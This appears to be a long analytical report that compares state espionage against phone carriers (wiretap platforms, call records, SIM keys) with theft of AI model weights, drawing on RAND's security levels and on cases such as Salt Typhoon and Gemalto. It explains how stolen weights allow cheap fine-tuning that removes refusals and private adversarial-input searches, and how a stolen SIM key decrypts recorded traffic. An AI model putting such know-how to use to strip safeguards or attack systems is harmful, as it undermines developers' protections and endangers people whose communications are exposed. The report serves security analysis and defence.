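# Phone intercept systems, subscriber data and AI model weights as targets for state espionage

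## The four targets and the argument that links them

Telephone carriers and the companies that train the most capable AI models both hold digital material that foreign intelligence services have reason to copy. A carrier holds the equipment that carries out court-ordered wiretaps, the logs of who called whom, and the secret numbers phones use to prove their identity to the network. An AI company holds model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which make up the model together with the code to run them.

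State attackers, meaning intelligence services and the groups that work for them, have already broken into carriers. In testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Lin (2026) listed telecommunications providers among the targets of Chinese state-sponsored groups. Lin cited Canadian authorities, who had reported that likely members of Salt Typhoon, a campaign against carriers, compromised Canadian telecommunications infrastructure. Whether state attackers will also go after model weights, and whether the owner would notice, depends partly on how similar the targets are.

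### One wiretap, from the court to the agency

A lawful intercept platform is the equipment and software a carrier uses to conduct court-ordered wiretaps and deliver the results to the authorities. In the United States, investigators first apply to a judge, asking for an order that the carrier supply all the information, facilities and technical help needed for the interception. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Surveillance*, part of a manual for federal prosecutors, they should also ask the judge to forbid the carrier and its staff from revealing the order or the investigation.

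According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the order must state that there is probable cause to believe that the named people are committing particular offences and that the tap will pick up particular communications about those offences. It must also state that ordinary investigation has failed, is unlikely to succeed or is too dangerous to try. The U.S. Code limits the interception to 30 days, and an extension requires a new application and new findings. Judges tend to grant the full period, and the U.S. Courts reported that the average original authorization in 2025 was 30 days. Wiretaps are also expensive, costing an average of $92,963 each that year, including installation and monitoring.

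Once the agency has the order, it goes to the carrier, where an employee has to switch the tap on. The U.S. *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (CALEA, 1994) permits activation within the carrier's switching premises only under a court order or other lawful authorization, and only with the "affirmative intervention of an individual officer or employee" of the carrier. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates carriers, also requires the carrier's own authorization. The FCC declined to set a fixed deadline and encouraged carriers to respond promptly (Federal Register, 1999).

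The platform then copies the target's calls and the accompanying signalling as they pass through the network. The FCC's *Additional assistance capability requirements for wireline, cellular, and PCS telecommunications carriers* (2021) calls the place where the carrier picks up this material an "intercept access point" and the agency's receiving end the "collection function". The copy leaves the carrier's premises over lines or equipment that the government has procured, and the person under surveillance should notice nothing.

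To carry out interceptions, the carrier has to keep an intercept target list, a record of which numbers or accounts are under surveillance and for which authority. CALEA requires the carrier to protect information about the government's interceptions, and the list is the most compact form of that information.

### What CALEA requires

Because of CALEA, American carriers have intercept systems ready before any order arrives. A carrier must be able to isolate one subscriber's communications and let the government intercept them. It must be able to do the same with that subscriber's call-identifying information, which covers the origin, direction, destination and termination of each communication. It must deliver both in a format that can be transmitted to another location. It must do all of this unobtrusively, while protecting communications outside the order and the secrecy of the interception.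 These requirements took effect in October 1998, four years after enactment, and remain in the U.S. Code under *Assistance capability requirements*. Under the same law, the Attorney General publishes how many simultaneous interceptions carriers must be able to handle.

The act does not let law enforcement dictate the design of a carrier's system. Nor does it require a carrier to decrypt what a customer has encrypted, unless the carrier supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. In 2005 the FCC extended the duty to broadband providers and to internet telephony that connects with the ordinary phone network. According to the FCC, carriers can build their own system, buy one from a vendor, or hire a "trusted third party" to access the network, run the intercepts and pass the results to law enforcement. The carrier remains responsible in every case, even though a company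 unknown to its subscribers may run the intercepts.

EPIC (2025), an American privacy organisation, summarises the act as a duty to assist lawful interception and a ban on interception without lawful authority. On its premises, the carrier enforces the ban through procedure, with an employee acting on a valid order. This is a good check on an overeager police officer but a much weaker one on an intruder who has taken over the employee's account.

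### Call records, subscriber keys and the subscriber database

Call records are a carrier's logs of who contacted whom, when, for how long and often from which cell (the area served by one radio mast). They do not contain what anyone said. Carriers keep them for billing and for running the network, so they cover every customer, including those who are not the subject of any court order.

Stored logs are easy to confuse with CALEA's call-identifying information, which a carrier hands over for one subscriber at a time. If an agency is authorised only to record the numbers dialled and received, CALEA says that this information may not disclose the subscriber's location beyond what the telephone number itself reveals. Stored logs have no such filter, so someone who copies them wholesale gets data on more people than a surveillance order would cover, often including their movements.

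A subscriber key, *K*, is a secret number stored both in the SIM card and at the carrier. When a phone connects, the network sends it a random number *r*. The SIM card computes a response *f*(*K*, *r*) by a standard procedure and sends it back. The carrier does the same calculation and compares the results. If they match, the card is genuine, since only a holder of *K* could have produced the response. Both sides also compute *g*(*K*, *r*) and use it to derive the temporary keys that encrypt traffic between the phone and the radio network.

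The key *K* is never sent over the air, but *r* is sent unencrypted, and the functions *f* and *g* may be public. Security therefore depends entirely on keeping *K* secret, because anyone who obtains a copy can compute what the card computes. The carrier's central subscriber database stores subscriber identities and their keys or credentials. The network needs this database whenever it authenticates a phone, so the carrier cannot keep it offline.

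### Model weights

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study of how AI companies could protect their models from theft, describes weights as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. *Security*, a talk on the FAR.AI website, describes them as massive matrices, or tables of numbers, that tend to sit in data centers. RAND reported that the weights of a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, took up terabytes of storage.

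Running a model consists mostly of multiplication. The software turns a user's text into lists of numbers, multiplies those lists by one matrix of weights after another, and ends with a probability for each fragment of text that could come next. It then picks a fragment and repeats the process. A developer can encrypt the weights on disk and in transit, and RAND expects this even at modest levels of security, but ordinary hardware has to decrypt them to do the multiplication. Cryptographers have methods for calculating on encrypted data, but these are far too slow for models of this size.

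The practical compromise is confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted everywhere except inside a protected part of the processor. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was the right next step, though in mid-2024 RAND judged the technology not yet ready for production. Subscriber keys pose the same problem on a smaller scale. A typical key is 16 bytes long, so a carrier can keep it in a small tamper-resistant device that calculates responses and never releases the key. Terabytes of weights, spread over many processors and serving customers around the clock, do not fit in such a device. RAND called for the development of an equivalent for AI. RAND's later *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes protecting the whole facility with strict partitions and one-way data links, and accepts limited connectivity and fixed software in exchange.

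### RAND's attackers and security levels

How much protection a target needs depends on who might attack it. RAND sorted attacks into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and matched each with a security level, SL1 to SL5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same attacker categories and adds a parallel scale for research know-how. The figures below are rough upper limits for a single operation.

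| Attacker category | People, time and budget | Matching level and what it is meant to stop |
|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | SL1: amateur attempts |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | SL2: most opportunistic attacks by professionals |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | SL3: crime syndicates and insiders |
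| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people of varied skills, a year, $10 million, plus state resources | SL4: most standard operations by such institutions |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion, plus state resources | SL5: most top-priority operations by such institutions |

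OC4 and OC5, the two strongest categories, differ in frequency as much as in budget. RAND estimates that each leading nation can run more than 100 standard (OC4) operations a year, while OC5 covers only the few to which it gives top priority. The security levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL4 has also met every requirement of SL1 to SL3. RAND is less confident about SL5 than about the lower levels. It says that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely" thwart its opponents, but only that someone "could plausibly" claim this of a system at SL5. In 2024 RAND thought SL5 was not yet achievable.

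The scale summarizes opinion, so it provides usable terms for comparing threats but measures them poorly. RAND interviewed about thirty people from government, the security industry and AI companies, who agreed about the lower levels and disagreed about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

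RAND includes the interception of communications infrastructure among the state resources it assumes OC4 and OC5 attackers have. Its catalogue of 38 ways to steal weights also lists eavesdropping and wiretaps, as well as access to secret material that undermines a protocol. A stolen subscriber key fits that last description well. What a state takes from a carrier can therefore help it against an AI developer, because the developer's engineers carry phones.

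### The argument

The comparison between the telephone targets and model weights can be put as four premises and a conclusion.

1. Each target is valuable enough for a top-tier state operation.
2. One point of access yields most of that value.
3. Few people hold privileged access, meaning permission to read or change what ordinary users cannot, so compromising a few of them suffices.
4. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may never know.

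The conclusion is that states that took wiretap platforms, call records and subscriber keys will also seek model weights, and that the owner of the weights may not find out.

No one appears to have published this argument in full. Its premises are a reconstruction, and the support for them on the AI side comes mainly from RAND's security advice to developers, which did not need the comparison with telephone systems.

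Comparing RAND's budget ceilings with training costs gives a rough check on the value of stolen weights. In 2024 RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A standard operation at $10 million would cost a twentieth of what Gemini Ultra's training did. A top-priority operation at the full $1 billion would cost five times as much as that training, so saved training costs alone could not justify it. The premise must therefore also depend on things that money buys slowly: data, algorithmic improvements, and what RAND calls the "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse" a stolen model. The thief would still need processors to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which RAND thinks the structure of the weights might reveal. However, a state reuses tools and infrastructure from one operation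 to the next, so the marginal cost of a theft can fall well below these ceilings.

Weights look most like the telephone targets in how concentrated they are. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast weights, a discrete digital artifact that a developer can centralise on secured servers, with research insights, which are scattered through code, documents, conversations and people's heads. RAND recommends that developers centralise their copies on a limited number of monitored systems, because many other controls depend on centralisation. Following this advice makes the weights more concentrated. But RAND also names five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, internal use, public service over the internet, and installation at another organisation's site. An attacker can therefore have several places to target, and each may give access to the whole model. The concentration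 of wiretap systems varies by carrier, since CALEA prescribes no central design.

The premise about people is the weakest of the four, because when fewer employees can copy the weights, an attacker also has fewer people to bribe, deceive or impersonate. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the developer cuts authorized access aggressively, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified, but neither group argued that it would increase the danger. A short list of people is still easier to study, and compromising one of them can gain an attacker a lot, but even that depends on what their access permits. Most work with a model does not require reading the weights in full, RAND observes, and a developer can let staff use them through an interface that resists copying.

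Subscribers are unlikely to notice a misused wiretap, because Congress required the wiretap platform to work without their noticing. The evidence that theft of weights would also go unnoticed is mixed. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks known to them had never become public, but somebody had evidently detected those attacks, so this is evidence of secrecy rather than of failure to detect. RAND also writes that most advanced intruders persist for years before discovery, but the work it cites is a study of zero-day vulnerabilities, software flaws unknown to the vendor, and the lifetime of a flaw is not the length of an intruder's stay. RAND also thinks the sheer size of the weights makes unauthorized copying easier to monitor or prevent. Earlier leaks, however, suggest that a theft could go unnoticed. RAND counted at least one case,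 and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time irreversibly leaked. The leaks, of models belonging to Meta and the French company Mistral, became known because copies appeared online, which would not happen if a state kept its copy to itself.

The two halves of the conclusion rest on different premises. Whether a state seeks the weights depends on their value. Concentration and the number of people with access affect only how hard the weights are to steal, so even if the premises about them are wrong, a state would still seek weights that were valuable enough. Whether the owner learns of the theft depends on detection, and a state might well steal the weights and be caught.

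Beyond its four premises, the argument also assumes that a stolen copy stays useful long enough to justify the effort, and that a state has no cheaper way to get the same abilities. One such way is distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, which RAND counts among the methods of attack. If either assumption is false, a sensible intelligence service might spend its money elsewhere even though all four premises are true.

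## What a state gains from each target

The argument's first premise is that each target is valuable enough for a top-tier state operation, which RAND estimates can cost up to $1 billion. People outside the intelligence services can't put a price on a wiretap list, but they can work out what a service could do with each kind of material. For wiretap data and call records, they can also compare this with actual intrusions.

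### Intercept target lists

An intelligence service with agents abroad wants to know which of them the host country has discovered. It can find out from the host country's list of intercept targets. Even if the list contains only phone numbers, the service can search it for the numbers it knows its agents use.

If a state with access to a phone intercept system finds that one of its agents' lines is tapped, it can withdraw the agent before an arrest, tell the agent to destroy evidence, or keep its other agents away. It can also leave the agent in place and use the tapped line to feed false information to whoever is listening.

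An agent's absence from the list is useful too, though less so. Suppose the service thinks there is a 20% chance that the host country is watching a particular agent, and that 60% of watched agents would appear on the stolen list. (The host may be watching the others through a different carrier, or without a wiretap.) If the agent is not on the list, the chance that the host is watching falls to

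(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8) ≈ 9%.

If the service had lists from enough carriers to cover 95% of watched agents, the chance would fall to about 1%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a service that already has one carrier's list would still want lists from others.

The service also has to be careful how it uses what it learns. If every watched agent flies home in the same week, the host country can guess why and will stop trusting what it hears on the remaining taps.

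### Google's surveillance orders

The earliest well-reported case involved email. In January 2010 Google disclosed that hackers in China had broken into its network. Nakashima (2013), in *Chinese hackers who breached Google gained access to sensitive data*, reported that the hackers had also reached a database with years of information on surveillance orders. Her sources were current and former US officials, most of them anonymous. The database covered thousands of orders from judges around the country that let investigators monitor suspects' email. The most sensitive were classified orders from the federal court that approves surveillance of foreign spies and diplomats. Google had not disclosed this part of the breach, and it declined to comment.

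Sources disagree about whether the hackers came for the database. *Google Aurora Hack Was Chinese Counterespionage Operation* (Schwartz, 2013) treats it as the purpose of the attack. Jeffrey Carr, a security consultant quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Aurora hackers may have accessed law enforcement targets* (2013), thought it was more likely a crime of opportunity, since the same group attacked more than 20 companies at once. David Aucsmith, a Microsoft official, at first seemed to support the first view when he told a conference that attackers at Microsoft had been looking for accounts under wiretap orders. He called this "brilliant counterintelligence", because the companies that receive court orders are presumably easier to break into than the FBI. He later said that he had not been citing any Microsoft analysis, and Microsoft denied that the attackers had breached its network. His reasoning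 is still sound, but his remarks can no longer be used as evidence that any attackers acted on it.

The FBI tried to measure the harm partly by checking whether people under surveillance had moved to other means of communication. According to Nakashima, the bureau's assessment showed no damage to national security. The hackers may have got little out of the database, but a service that wanted to feed the FBI false information would have told its agents to keep using the same accounts, and a check for changed habits would not have detected that.

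### What Salt Typhoon took

Salt Typhoon was a much larger campaign. The FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2024) said in a joint statement on 13 November 2024 that hackers affiliated with China had compromised several telecommunications companies. The hackers had stolen customers' call records and copied some of the material that American investigators had sought from the carriers under court orders. They had also compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics.

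The agencies did not name the carriers or the victims, or give a number for the call records. They did not specify what the court-order information was, and it could have included a list of intercept targets or only some of the material that carriers had collected for investigators. They also did not say that the hackers had taken control of an intercept platform.

Press reports went further, and The Record's *US agencies confirm Beijing-linked telecom breach involving call records of politicians, wiretaps* summarises the earlier ones. The Wall Street Journal and the New York Times had named AT&T, Verizon and Lumen as victims and reported that the hackers specifically targeted the systems used for wiretaps. They also reported that the hackers sought data from the phones of Donald Trump, JD Vance and members of Kamala Harris's staff. Politico had reported that the call records included where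 people were when they took a call. Politico's later *FBI declares suspected Chinese hack of US surveillance system* (2026) reported that the hackers took the records of millions of Americans and had been able to view FBI wiretap data.

In December 2024 Anne Neuberger, then deputy national security adviser, told reporters that investigators had identified a ninth American company that had been hacked. *A massive Chinese campaign just gave Beijing unprecedented access to private texts* (Tucker, 2024) reports that she said a "large number" of the affected people were in the Washington area, and that officials believed the hackers wanted to find out who owned which phone and then spy on the calls and texts of government targets. The administration had also said that the campaign affected dozens of countries. The Chinese government denied responsibility.

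If the attribution is right, a state made a long effort against many carriers, which supports the idea that carriers as a whole are valuable targets. It is weaker evidence for the value of intercept platforms in particular. ASIS, an association of security professionals, listed the wiretap systems as one of three things the hackers obtained, along with call records and the live calls of specific people. No official has said publicly how much of the effort went into each, or whether China learned the name of any agent under surveillance.

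### The FBI's own system

In 2026 intruders reached surveillance data at the FBI, the agency that receives it. On 17 February the bureau began investigating abnormal log information on one of its systems, according to a notice to Congress quoted in AP's *FBI investigating ‘suspicious’ cyber activity on system holding sensitive surveillance information* (2026). The system is unclassified and holds the results of pen registers, which log the numbers a phone dials, and trap and trace devices, which log the numbers that call it. Neither device records what anyone says. The system also holds personal information about people under FBI investigation.

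The FBI later confirmed that the intruders had got in through a third party, and that the breach was a "major incident" under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act. Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior official in the FBI's cyber division, told Politico that she knew of no such finding about the FBI's own systems since at least 2020. The label alone is not evidence of what the intruders learned, because an incident can qualify either by compromising personal data or by endangering national security, and Politico could not establish which applied.

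Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets' phone numbers* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the breach had exposed the phone numbers of people the FBI was monitoring. A source told CNN that the bureau uses the system to manage wiretaps and foreign intelligence warrants (Reid, Lyngaas and colleagues, *FBI investigating 'suspicious' cyber activities on critical surveillance network*, 2026), and Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a 'Major Incident'* (2026) describes the networks in similar terms. If that is right, the intruders may have come close to something more valuable than any one carrier's list of taps, since the FBI's own records would cover its taps at every carrier. However, the passages of the notice that AP and Politico quote mention only surveillance results and personal information.

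The link to China is unofficial, and the FBI did not name a culprit in its notice. Politico cited anonymous officials, and the Wall Street Journal also reported a suspected Chinese connection, but Nextgov/FCW could not independently confirm one.

A number in pen-register data is weaker evidence that investigators suspect its owner than a number on a wiretap list. A judge must find probable cause to approve a wiretap, but for a pen register in a criminal case, a government lawyer only has to certify that the information is likely to be relevant to an ongoing investigation. The data also covers everyone who called the suspect, including people with no connection to the case. Even so, John Fokker, a former Dutch police official now at the security company Trellix, told Nextgov/FCW that such data could warn a foreign intelligence service whom to cut ties with or bring home.

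### What call records reveal

Neuberger said the hackers first find out whose phone it is and then decide whether to listen. The first step depends on how much call records reveal on their own, which two well-known studies have measured.

*Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) analysed 15 months of phone location data on 1.5 million people in a small European country. The data contained no names. Each time someone made or received a call or text, the carrier logged the hour and the nearest antenna. Four of these points, picked at random from one person's record, matched no one else's record in 95% of cases. Two points were enough to single out more than half of the people.

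The result is less surprising given that the network had about 6,500 antennas. If the 1.5 million people were scattered over them at random, about 230 would share an antenna at any given hour. The chance that any of the others would also share a particular person's next antenna would be only a few in a hundred. Real people follow the same roads to the same offices, so it takes more points to tell them apart. Blurring the data does little to prevent identification, because uniqueness fell only as roughly the one-tenth power of the resolution. Making the data ten times coarser would leave about 80% of the uniqueness (10 to the power of −0.1 is 0.79).

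To put a name to a record, even a unique one, an intelligence service has to know from another source where the person was on a few occasions. For a diplomat or a minister, it can often get this from newspapers. Once it has found the right record, it can see everywhere else the person used the phone, including places the newspapers did not report.

Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell (2016), in *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata*, studied who contacted whom, without using antenna locations. For the study, 823 volunteers installed an Android app that collected the logs of about 250,000 calls and 1.2 million texts. The researchers first tried to identify who the numbers belonged to. An automated search of public sources such as Facebook and Yelp identified 32% of a large sample. When they added manual searches and a cheap commercial database for a sample of 250 numbers, they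 identified 82%.

The researchers then looked for sensitive facts. One volunteer had spoken with a cardiology practice, a pharmacy and the hotline for a device that monitors heart rhythm, and the researchers inferred a heart condition. Another had called a dealer in semi-automatic rifles and a manufacturer's support line, and they inferred that this person owned a semi-automatic rifle. They corroborated both inferences with public information. They also estimated how many people an analyst could reach by starting with one person and moving to that person's contacts, then to the contacts' contacts. Under the limits that applied to the NSA at the time, the analyst could reach around 25,000 people.

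The volunteers chose to take part, so they were not a representative sample, and the researchers checked only a handful of the sensitive inferences. Unlike the researchers, however, a state attacker can combine a carrier's records with other stolen databases and is not limited to two steps. Where the records include cells, it has both the movements and the contacts of the same people. Most of those people are of no interest to it, but having everyone's records means it does not need to know in advance whom it is looking for.

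### How a stolen subscriber key opens recorded traffic

A subscriber key is of little use without encrypted traffic to decrypt. But if an intelligence service has recorded the encrypted radio traffic between a minister's phone and the nearest mast, and later obtains the key *K* from that phone's SIM card, it can decrypt the recording.

The recording includes the unencrypted random number *r*, so the service can compute *g*(*K*, *r*) and derive the same temporary key, *k*, as the SIM card and the carrier did. (Some carriers build a secret constant of their own into the functions, in which case the service needs that as well.)

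Mobile networks commonly encrypt traffic by combining it with a keystream, a long run of bits that both sides generate from *k* and a counter *n* that is not secret. Call the message *m* and the keystream *s*(*k*, *n*). The phone transmits

*c* = *m* ⊕ *s*(*k*, *n*),

where ⊕ compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Applying the same keystream a second time cancels the first:

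*c* ⊕ *s*(*k*, *n*) = *m*.

If the message is 1011 and the keystream is 0110, the phone transmits 1101. Combining 1101 with the same keystream gives back 1011. The intelligence service decrypts the message the same way the carrier's equipment does, so it doesn't need to find a flaw in the cipher.

The method works on old recordings as well as new ones, because every temporary key is computed from *K* and a number that anyone within range could have picked up. Some other systems avoid this with forward secrecy. The two sides agree on a fresh secret for each session and then delete it, so a thief who later steals their long-term key still cannot read what they sent in earlier sessions.

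A stolen key gives a service narrower access than an intercept platform does. Someone has to put a receiver near the phone, and the key decrypts only the radio link. If the minister uses a messaging app with end-to-end encryption, the messages stay encrypted even after the service decrypts that link. But after the theft, the service can listen discreetly, without touching the carrier's network again, so keys are most attractive to a service that already has people and equipment in the right city.

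### What a thief can do with weights

The case that model weights are valuable rests less on past intrusions than on what the models can do. Their value also depends on what the state already has. A state whose own companies are close to the frontier gains only the difference between their best model and the stolen one.

The simplest gain from stealing model weights is private, unrestricted use, provided the thief has the processors to run the model. A company that sells access over the internet trains its model to refuse certain requests. It can also screen requests and answers with separate filters and close the accounts of customers who misuse the service. The filters and account records are not part of the weights, so they don't apply to a stolen copy. Privacy may matter to an intelligence service as much as the missing filters, since a log of everything its officers had asked an American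 model would be valuable to American counterintelligence.

A stolen model retains the refusals it learned in training, but the thief can remove them by training it further. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) describes doing this to an openly released Meta model for less than $200, using a single graphics processor. The modified model refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two tests. That model is old and small by current standards, so the cost today would be different. Further training can also add abilities. For example, an intelligence service could train the model on classified documents that it would never upload to a foreign company.

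A copy of the weights also helps a state attack the systems that the victim still operates. The state can calculate exactly how each change to an input alters the model's output, and use this to search for inputs that make the model misbehave. It can try as many as it likes without the developer seeing the failures. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, searched for such inputs on open models and found that many also worked on commercial models whose weights they did not have, though success varied widely between companies' models. A thief with the target model's own weights would not have to rely on inputs carrying over from other models, although the developer's filters might still stop them. The thief could use its copy to prepare attacks on a foreign ministry or army that used the same model.

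Stealing a model's weights also saves a state some research. The weights are the result of a training run and reflect data and methods that the developer may have spent years improving. They give the state a strong starting point for its own work, but it still has to learn how to build the next model because the weights do not contain the training procedure.

Cyber capability has become the most direct reason for an intelligence service to want a model. In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's system for classifying dangerous abilities. The 2025 edition of the framework reserved this level for models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. If OpenAI's assessment of its own product is roughly right, a thief could use the model to carry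 out further thefts, possibly from phone carriers. RAND assumes that a top-priority operation involves 1,000 people, and a model that did some of their work would make the next operation cheaper.

### The encryption warnings of December 2026

An AI company's most capable models might help a state that intercepts communications to break encryption. On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, announced that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use. The NSA said these discoveries, together with quantum computing, posed a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. It told operators of military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to its recommended standards, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried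 by Hindustan Times as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

On the same day, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director signed a milder joint statement, which said that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptographic systems, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Both statements can be true, since a threat can be significant without being immediate or widespread. The NSA's advisory was also meant for agencies that handle national security systems, and some of their information must stay secret for a long time.

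The agencies have not disclosed what the companies found. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the joint statement does not identify the affected systems, and that the agencies expect criminals and American adversaries to obtain similar AI capabilities eventually. People in the industry interpreted the announcements differently. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed and called it "a big deal", according to WPXI. Joseph Hall of Quantum Secure Encryption told the Wall Street Journal that the government was not issuing a dire warning.

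A US official told the Wall Street Journal that the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery from the one in Anthropic's papers on lattice cryptography, released two days earlier. Lattice cryptography relies on mathematical problems that researchers believe even quantum computers cannot solve, and two of the new American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use it. Anthropic's statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), describes a quantum algorithm that would solve some of these problems faster than earlier methods, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses. At practical sizes, it is far slower than existing attacks.

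Independent researchers agreed that the attack is impractical. Three of them told NPR that it would require a quantum computer with many more atoms than the observable universe contains (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). But Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the type used in both standards, while three other papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, a group of outside cryptographers expected improvements to the attack soon but did not know whether these could ever threaten the standards.

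Anthropic found the results with unreleased Claude models, and shared drafts with outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing. A state with a copy of such a model's weights could run similar searches in secret. If it found a practical weakness, it could read other countries' traffic until somebody else discovered the same weakness, and it might also be able to read traffic it had recorded years before. The NSA warned in the same announcement that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they could. It is unknown how often a stolen model would produce a useful discovery, or how much computing and expert guidance this would take. CBS News also pointed out that thieves might target the discoveries themselves. For some purposes these would be a better target than the weights, since a finished algorithm can fit in a short document and needs no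 data center to run.

### Information about people and the ability to act

The telephone targets and the weights differ most in what the thief gets. Wiretap lists and call records are information about particular people. An intelligence service can learn from them that the FBI is watching a certain agent, or that a certain official visits a certain address on Thursdays. Someone still has to act on this information, which is useful only for purposes connected with those people. Subscriber keys are a partial exception because they are tools, but they only produce more information about the people who carry the phones.

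A state that steals model weights can use the model to write software, look for flaws in other people's systems, or sort through stolen records faster than its analysts can. It can also use the model against targets it had not thought of at the time of the theft. The weights contain little that an intelligence service would want to know about anyone, but a ministry of defence or a national AI company might want the model's abilities as much as an intelligence service does.

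Salt Typhoon is evidence that a state will make a great effort to learn about people, which is the ordinary business of intelligence services. It is weaker evidence that a state would make the same effort to acquire a capability, such as an AI model's weights. Thefts of industrial technology are a better precedent for that. The Google intrusion was partly such a theft, since the hackers who reached the database of surveillance orders also stole source code for Google's search engine, according to Nakashima.

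## How much a single point of access yields

The argument's second premise is that one point of access yields most of a target's value. Whether this is true depends mainly on how the owner stores the material, and less on how much there is to copy.

### The size of each target

The subscriber keys of 100 million customers, at 16 bytes each, take up 1.6 GB, less than many high-definition films. A thief also needs to know which key belongs to which SIM card. Adding each card's 15-digit identity number as plain text brings the total to 3.1 GB.

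Call records take up more space. In an indictment, US prosecutors accused two men of stealing "approximately 50 billion" call and text records from a large carrier, according to ITPro Today's *Charges Unsealed for Alleged Hackers of Snowflake Customers*. The records covered 185 days, an average of 270 million a day. If each record takes up 100 bytes, enough for two phone numbers, a date, a duration and a cell, one day of records takes up 27 GB and the full set 5 TB.

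The 100-byte figure is an assumption, and not all of the 50 billion records are single calls. In a letter to the carrier, AT&T, US Senator Grassley (2024) described the data as counts of interactions and total call durations for a day or a month, so one record can cover several calls. The totals fit his description, since 50 billion records for 100 million customers over 185 days is fewer than three per customer per day. Raw logs, with a line for every call and text, would be larger.

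A model's size in bytes is its number of parameters (individual weights) multiplied by the bytes used for each. Mistral Large 4 has a published count of 1.05 trillion parameters, so it takes up 1.05 TB at one byte per parameter and 2.1 TB at two.

| Material | Assumed contents | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept target list | 10,000 entries of 100 bytes | 1 MB |
| Subscriber keys | 100 million keys of 16 bytes | 1.6 GB |
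| One day of call records | 270 million records of 100 bytes | 27 GB |
| 185 days of call records | 50 billion records of 100 bytes | 5 TB |
| Model weights | 1.05 trillion parameters of one or two bytes | 1.05 to 2.1 TB |

The weights are at least 650 times the size of the keys, but smaller than half a year of one carrier's call records. Call records compress well because they repeat the same numbers and dates, so the thieves may have moved far less than 5 TB. Even so, criminals have copied data on roughly the scale of a large model. RAND may still be right that size makes weights easier to guard, but that depends on how fast data can leave the network and whether anyone is monitoring it.

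### The Gemalto operation

Carriers generally buy SIM cards from specialised manufacturers, which put a key on each card and send the carrier a file with the keys for the whole batch. The largest manufacturer, the Dutch company Gemalto, made some 2 billion cards a year and served about 450 carriers, according to The Intercept (2015).

Secret documents that The Intercept obtained from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described an operation in 2010 and 2011 by GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, with support from the NSA. GCHQ searched the communications of employees at SIM makers, carriers and equipment companies for people who handled keys, and collected key files in transit between companies. According to one slide, GCHQ had planted malware on several of Gemalto's computers and believed "we have their entire network".

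The yield varied enormously between points of access. In one two-week trial, GCHQ went through the email of 130 people and found nearly 8,000 keys, or about 60 per person. In another, it searched six email addresses and found 85,000, or about 14,000 per address. GCHQ's *PCS Harvesting at Scale* (2010) mentions lists of several hundred thousand keys as the best case, and many messages that contained only a few each. A GCHQ slide, *CCNE Successes January 10 March 10 Trial*, lists 300,000 keys for a Somali provider among the "big finds". At 16 bytes each, those keys take up 4.8 MB, small enough to attach to an email.

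The Intercept put the total at millions of keys in three months. The batches it lists add up to only about 400,000, so the total must include others that the article leaves out. Several million keys would still cover well under 1% of the cards Gemalto made in a year.

Six days after the article appeared, Gemalto (2015) published the results of an internal investigation. The company thought an operation by the two agencies had "probably happened", but denied that it could have led to a massive theft of keys. According to Gemalto, the attackers had breached only its office networks, which did not hold the keys, and it had found no intrusion in the isolated networks that did. It had detected two sophisticated attacks in 2010, one on a French office in June and one in July that used fake emails to a carrier, but had not learned who was behind them. It also said that by 2010 most of its customers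 already received their keys through a secure transfer system.

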